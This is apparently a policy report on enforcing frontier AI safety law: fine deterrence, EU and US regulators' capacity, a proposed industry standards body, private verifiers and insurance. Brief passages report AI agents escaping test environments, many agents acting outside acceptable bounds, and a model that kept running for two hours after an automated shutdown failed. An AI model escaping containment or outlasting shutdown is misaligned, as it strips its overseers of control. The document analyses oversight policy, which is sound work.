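Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion gains $100 million by skipping a safety test. The EU's maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. That would deter the company if the chance of being caught and fined were above about 8 per cent ($100 million divided by $1.2 billion). A single fine of $1 million, which is about 13 minutes of the company's turnover, would never deter it, because the company would still be $99 million better off even if it were certain to be caught.

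A gain of $100 million is plausible, since it is less than one day's turnover at such a company. If a new model would add a tenth to turnover and a test delays it by a month, the company loses about $333 million in sales. The EU fine would then deter the company only if p were above 28 per cent. The true gain would be smaller than $333 million, because profits would be lower than sales and some customers would buy later.

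Making the company give up its gain helps less than one might expect. It then keeps G only if nobody catches it, and the condition becomes:

p > G / (G + F)

If a regulator took away the $100 million gained from a breach and added a $1 million fine, the probability of detection (p) would still have to exceed 99 per cent to deter the breach. With the EU's maximum fine, taking away the gain would lower the required probability only from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent. Taking away profits works well for breaches that are almost certain to come to light, but many breaches by frontier developers are not.

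In the lawsuit against OpenAI, the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to at most $400,000. To reach $100 million against a single defendant, it would have to find 40,000 violations. Counts that high are possible when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The claim about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the break-ins.

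The formula leaves out other consequences that worry companies. A court order can stop a product or force a company to rebuild its test systems, which may cost more than the fine. Business customers might avoid a developer with a record of breaking safety rules, and skilled employees might leave. Because of these consequences, even a small fine can deter companies if the finding of a violation attracts attention.

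The formula also omits other factors that make fines less effective. Three per cent is the maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. A fine that arrives years later may not influence a manager who has to meet this month's release date. Officials may also hesitate to fine an American developer, even when the evidence is good, because they fear political retaliation. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in a competition case.

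A company also can't weigh the penalty for a breach it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, did not choose to attack Hugging Face and risk a fine. A penalty can still encourage companies to look for problems, but only if it covers companies that negligently miss them. The EU can fine a company for negligence, while SB 53's duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident.

Higher fines may even backfire where authorities depend on what companies report. If companies respond to larger fines by recording less or interpreting the rules more narrowly, they become less likely to be fined, and the expected fine could shrink. But current state fines are so small that raising them would probably do more good than harm. Better detection would help more reliably, but it depends on whether authorities have the staff and access to investigate for themselves.

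### Staff, money and technical access

The AI Office has the widest powers and a small staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported in the summer that the two units dealing with AI regulation and the safety of the most advanced models employ a total of 71 people. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

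The office would still have only about 111 people in those units after the planned recruitment, and not all of them would work on models. If the forecast is right and more than 100 models exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, there could be about one model or more per person. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The office will have to choose a few models to examine closely and rely on documents for the rest.

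The office has some scientific help. In August the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, would advise the office on testing models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The scientific panel had also just held its first meeting.

In the United States, the authorities differ in what they lack:

| Authority | Resources | Access to models | What it can order |
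|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 71 staff in two units | Can demand access, up to the weights and the computers that host the model | Safeguards, withdrawal and fines, through the Commission |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 sets no staffing level and charges developers no fee | No right to inspect models under SB 53; subpoenas and court-ordered disclosure | Nothing without a court |
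| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Its predecessor could receive up to $10 million in 2024 | Agreements with developers | Nothing |

CAISI has the most relevant technical experience of the American authorities, but it tests models by agreement with the companies. Its predecessor's budget was also small for the task. By comparison, Britain in 2023 gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI institute.

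California can compel answers but has less technical expertise of its own. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. Much of the public case against OpenAI relies on information that the company and outside investigators had already disclosed.

The state also profits from the companies it polices. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This did not stop Bonta from suing, but legislators might hesitate to fund stricter supervision.

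Combining these strengths would help. For instance, CAISI could lend its testers to states, or the AI Office could share methods with CAISI and the states. Test results would be harder to share because they can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

### Bills in Congress

Besides the FRONTIER Act in the House, Congress is considering the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. The Senate bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

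A daily fine grows for as long as the breach continues. After four days it would equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and after a year it would reach about $91 million. Even if detection were certain, the developer that gained $100 million by skipping a test would lose money overall only after 400 days of fines. Daily fines therefore work best against a breach that a company can end, such as refusing to hand over documents. They are less effective when a company has released a model without a test, unless the law treats every day on the market as a new breach.

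A permanent board could build expertise between crises, whereas a judge under Anthropic's draft would act only when the government asked for an order. But the companies would also have years to influence the board, the danger that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outside groups to guard against.

### Attempts to override state law

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override their rules, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered banning states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the proposed ban in July by 99 votes to 1. California had opposed it, arguing that the technology changes quickly and states can respond faster, as the state's Attorney General recalled in *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

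Supporters tried again that autumn to attach the provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a judge strikes them down.

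The best argument for federal pre-emption is that developers release the same model everywhere, so 50 different sets of rules would waste effort. For frontier models this is still mostly a future problem, because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident and ask for similar documents. National security is a better reason for a federal role, since states can't easily assess classified threats. But it justifies adding federal tests, which could exist alongside state disclosure rules.

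Removing the state laws would also remove most current enforcement in the United States, along with the evidence that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want to use for later laws.

The effect of a federal override on California's case against OpenAI depends largely on the override's wording. The case relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws that apply to every business, so an override limited to disclosures, audits and incident reports, as in Anthropic's October draft, might leave it intact. A broader ban on state action against AI developers could end the case before a court decides whether OpenAI's tests were lawful.

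## Industry standards bodies and licensed private overseers

Public authorities lack the staff and technical skill to supervise frontier developers closely. Governments could hand part of the work to industry-funded private bodies. Such a body could be an association that polices its members, a licensed firm that competes with others to supervise developers, or an insurer that charges careless companies more. The United States has tried versions of all three in other industries, with mixed results.

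### How FINRA supervises brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, and members' fees fund most of its work. Its staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm generally can't do business with the public.

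The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's important rule changes, and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its directors.

The SEC has had to use its authority over a private overseer. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept trading expensive for investors. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police those dealers, had not stopped them. The SEC censured it in 1996 and had it commit $100 million to better supervision over five years.

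In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may use government power only under a public agency's supervision. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to bar companies from the market, it would probably have to assign an agency to supervise that body.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

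In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The following month he stepped down from running Google's AI work, though he still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

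The companies tentatively call the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch had been reported by early December.

SAFA would support outside testers who examine models before release, write guidelines for incident reports, define what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also test models itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Some members thought CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had too few resources to do all the testing itself.

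| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, mostly with SEC approval | SAFA |
| Who must join | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Nobody by law; membership rules undecided |
| Who pays | Members | Undecided; Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's examiners | Outside testers and auditors, and possibly SAFA |
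| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Who oversees it | The SEC and the courts | No government body |

SAFA differs most from FINRA in the features that make FINRA's rules binding. A developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if others cared about membership, for instance if business customers or insurers refused to deal with non-members.

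The candidates under discussion also raise questions about independence. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes could end up advising a body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and Christiano could end up advising a body that judges OpenAI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so these conflicts may never arise. FINRA's rules require more of its governors to come from outside the industry than from inside it, and SAFA could adopt the same requirement.

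### Meta's opposition and the antitrust question

The founders originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and both explanations may be true. The White House told the three companies to reach consensus within the industry first.

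According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. He has still signed the White House Accord for Meta, so he isn't against every outside check. 李 reports that SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Without Meta, SAFA's rules wouldn't cover one of the largest American developers, and SAFA's members might be reluctant to accept delays that a rival could ignore.

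Antitrust law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that close SEC supervision protected some of the brokers' joint rules from antitrust claims. SAFA would have no supervising agency, so it would not have this protection. A 2004 federal law reduces the damages that standards bodies can face if they meet conditions such as openness and a balance of interests, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part.

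The legal risk depends on what SAFA does. Publishing a method for testing models is fairly safe. An agreement to delay releases, or to stop dealing with developers that fail a test, would look much more like a conspiracy against competitors. The sanctions most likely to make SAFA's rules effective would therefore carry the greatest legal risk. The FTC's chairman has said he is "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption.

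Smaller developers have some reason to worry too. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Giving small developers and outsiders votes on the standards would answer part of his complaint and help SAFA meet the conditions of the 2004 law.

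### When industry policing has worked

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best American example of an industry policing its own safety. Electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All the country's commercial nuclear operators belong to it and fund it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each nuclear plant roughly every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. The team grades the plant, and INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where executives whose plants did badly have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

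Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000. INPO was only partly responsible, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also became stricter after the accident, and the sale of plants to specialist operators in the late 1990s improved how the plants were run. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

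Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, found that the NRC's power in the background was essential to INPO's success.

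Another condition, which gave Rees his title, was that nuclear operators believed one more serious accident could turn the public against every plant, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. They also had similar equipment and, in the 1980s, mostly served separate regions, so they could easily share what they learned.

Frontier developers have some of this shared interest. After the Hugging Face attack, officials investigated several AI companies, not just OpenAI. But developers compete for the same customers, and one company's scandal can bring business to another. Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release, which is close to INPO's method. Engineers visiting a nuclear plant learned little that their employer could use to take customers, but at an AI company they might see a rival's next product. Permanent staff with no ties to a competitor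 would be a better choice.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members had to take part, but at first there were no outside inspections and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the programme. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. SAFA would start with more outside testing than Responsible Care had, but so far its sanctions are no clearer and no regulator like the NRC backs it.

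### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes that private regulators compete for clients. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, then license private regulators, each with its own rules and methods for achieving it. Companies would have to buy supervision from one but could choose which. The government could suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence if the regulator's clients missed the target.

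Licensing private regulators would give governments access to expertise they can't easily hire, because these regulators could pay staff more than a ministry can. They could also change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. A developer unhappy with one regulator's slow or clumsy tests could switch to another, which would give regulators a reason to develop cheaper and better tests.

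But the government has to be able to see whether a regulator is meeting its target. While it can count car accidents, it can't wait for AI catastrophes, which would be too rare to show which regulators are any good. Suppose two regulators each supervise five developers for ten years. The strict one keeps each developer's annual chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, and the lenient one allows 2 per cent. The strict regulator has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting through the decade without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰), so the government could learn very little from a clean record.

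Officials would therefore have to judge regulators on things that happen more often, such as agents escaping from test environments or safeguards failing in trials. To choose those measures well and check the numbers, the government would still need some of the expertise it hoped to get from the regulators.

### California's SB 813

California has adopted a much milder version. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

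The state's Government Operations Agency approves the verifiers. An applicant must show its qualifications and propose the tests and methods it would use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it would assess. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance after a misleading report or a security lapse. The Act gives the agency until January 2028 to prepare, but Governor Newsom ordered it to finish by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

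Developers also help draft the standards. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include what the verifier found at any company, so legislators couldn't use it to tell whether a verifier passes everyone.

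The legal benefit for developers is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, but the person suing could reply that the company had learned from the audit about the problem that caused the harm. Mondaq notes that the clause's exact meaning is unclear.

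An earlier version offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a summary under which developers of certified models would have been presumed to have exercised reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance went further, offering certified developers protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Strong legal protection would persuade more developers to join, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them and leave victims worse off if the certifier was wrong. The enacted law avoids that danger but gives developers little reason to hire a verifier.

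The state may soon make outside verification compulsory for large developers. In November, a panel that included Gillian Hadfield advised on recommendations that would do so.

| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 | California's November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Government sets results; private regulators write the detail | State identifies standards; verifiers propose methods | State sets minimum standards; verifiers turn them into tests |
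| Who must take part | Every company the government chooses to regulate | Nobody | Large frontier developers |
| Who pays | The companies | The companies that volunteer | The companies |
| Main sanction | A regulator can lose its licence | A verifier can lose its status | A verifier can lose its licence; the state could halt a dangerous model |
| Who oversees the overseer | The licensing government | Government Operations Agency | State regulators, who receive unredacted findings |

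The recommendations cannot bind anyone without legislation, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes no similar promise about verifiers.

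### Overseers that compete by being lenient

A company that can choose its overseer may choose the most lenient one. Evidence for this comes from New York, where the state licenses private garages to check vehicle exhaust emissions and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

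Companies that issue bonds pay credit rating agencies to rate how safe the bonds are. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that when a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from the two established agencies became more favourable and predicted defaults less well. A US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

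AI evaluators have so few possible clients that they may feel more pressure than a garage does. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Evaluators that take no fees can still depend on a developer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

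Vehicle inspectors and rating agencies also needed official recognition for much of their work, so licences alone don't prevent leniency. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule, but both leave developers free to switch to a more lenient verifier.

California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. This is the most promising remedy, because developers could no longer reward lenient auditors, and random assignment was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. But it would remove one benefit Hadfield and Clark wanted, which is that developers could move to an overseer with better methods. The state could keep some of that benefit by giving more work to overseers whose findings hold up best when someone repeats the tests.

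How the government pays overseers matters too. In *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) model regulatory markets and warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave just well enough to pass the tests in use, and regulators would gain little from developing better ones. Bova and his colleagues instead propose rewarding every regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. This is only a model, and the government would need its own testers to discover what a regulator had missed.

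### Insurance as enforcement

An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because it pays when its client causes harm. It can charge a careful developer less, refuse to cover a careless one, and attach conditions to its cover. For example, it could require a developer to prove every month that it can stop a running model. This would be useful because, Fladgate reports, an automated shutdown failed on 20 September 2026 and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

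Under this arrangement, the insurer writes the rules and the developer pays through its premium. A developer that breaks the rules faces a higher premium or loses its cover. Developers don't have to take part unless a law, lender or customer requires insurance, and none of the state laws on frontier models does. State insurance regulators oversee insurers mainly to make sure they can pay claims, and the regulators have no particular expertise in AI safety.

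Inspection by insurers has worked for dangers that they understood well. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it covered and refused to insure unsafe ones. Boilers exploded often enough for its engineers to learn which faults were dangerous.

Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose ten frontier developers operate for five years without causing a $10 billion loss. By the rule used for test results, those 50 company-years rule out only annual probabilities above about 6 per cent. The expected loss per developer could therefore be anything up to $600 million a year, but would be only $1 million if the true probability were one in 10,000. An insurer has no good way to choose between these figures, or to say how much a particular safeguard should reduce the premium.

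The insurer must also have the $10 billion available in case the loss occurs. If its investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, that comes to $500 million a year, far more than the expected loss in the optimistic case. Insurers normally spread such costs over many independent risks, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

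Smaller incidents could provide some evidence. According to an Axios report that Fladgate cites, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents acting outside acceptable bounds. An insurer with access to those records could see which safeguards reduce the number of escapes, but it still wouldn't know how many escapes to expect for each catastrophe.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was too high. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under SB 53. Insurers can also become too lenient, because if disasters are rare enough,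 managers may collect premiums and bonuses for years before anyone learns that the price was too low.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, determines who pays for large losses from nuclear accidents. It requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause.

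A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, which competition now discourages. With only about ten members, a $16 billion pool would cost each up to $1.6 billion after a disaster. That is 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, but it would bankrupt many smaller ones. Setting contributions by revenue would spare small developers, though revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are.
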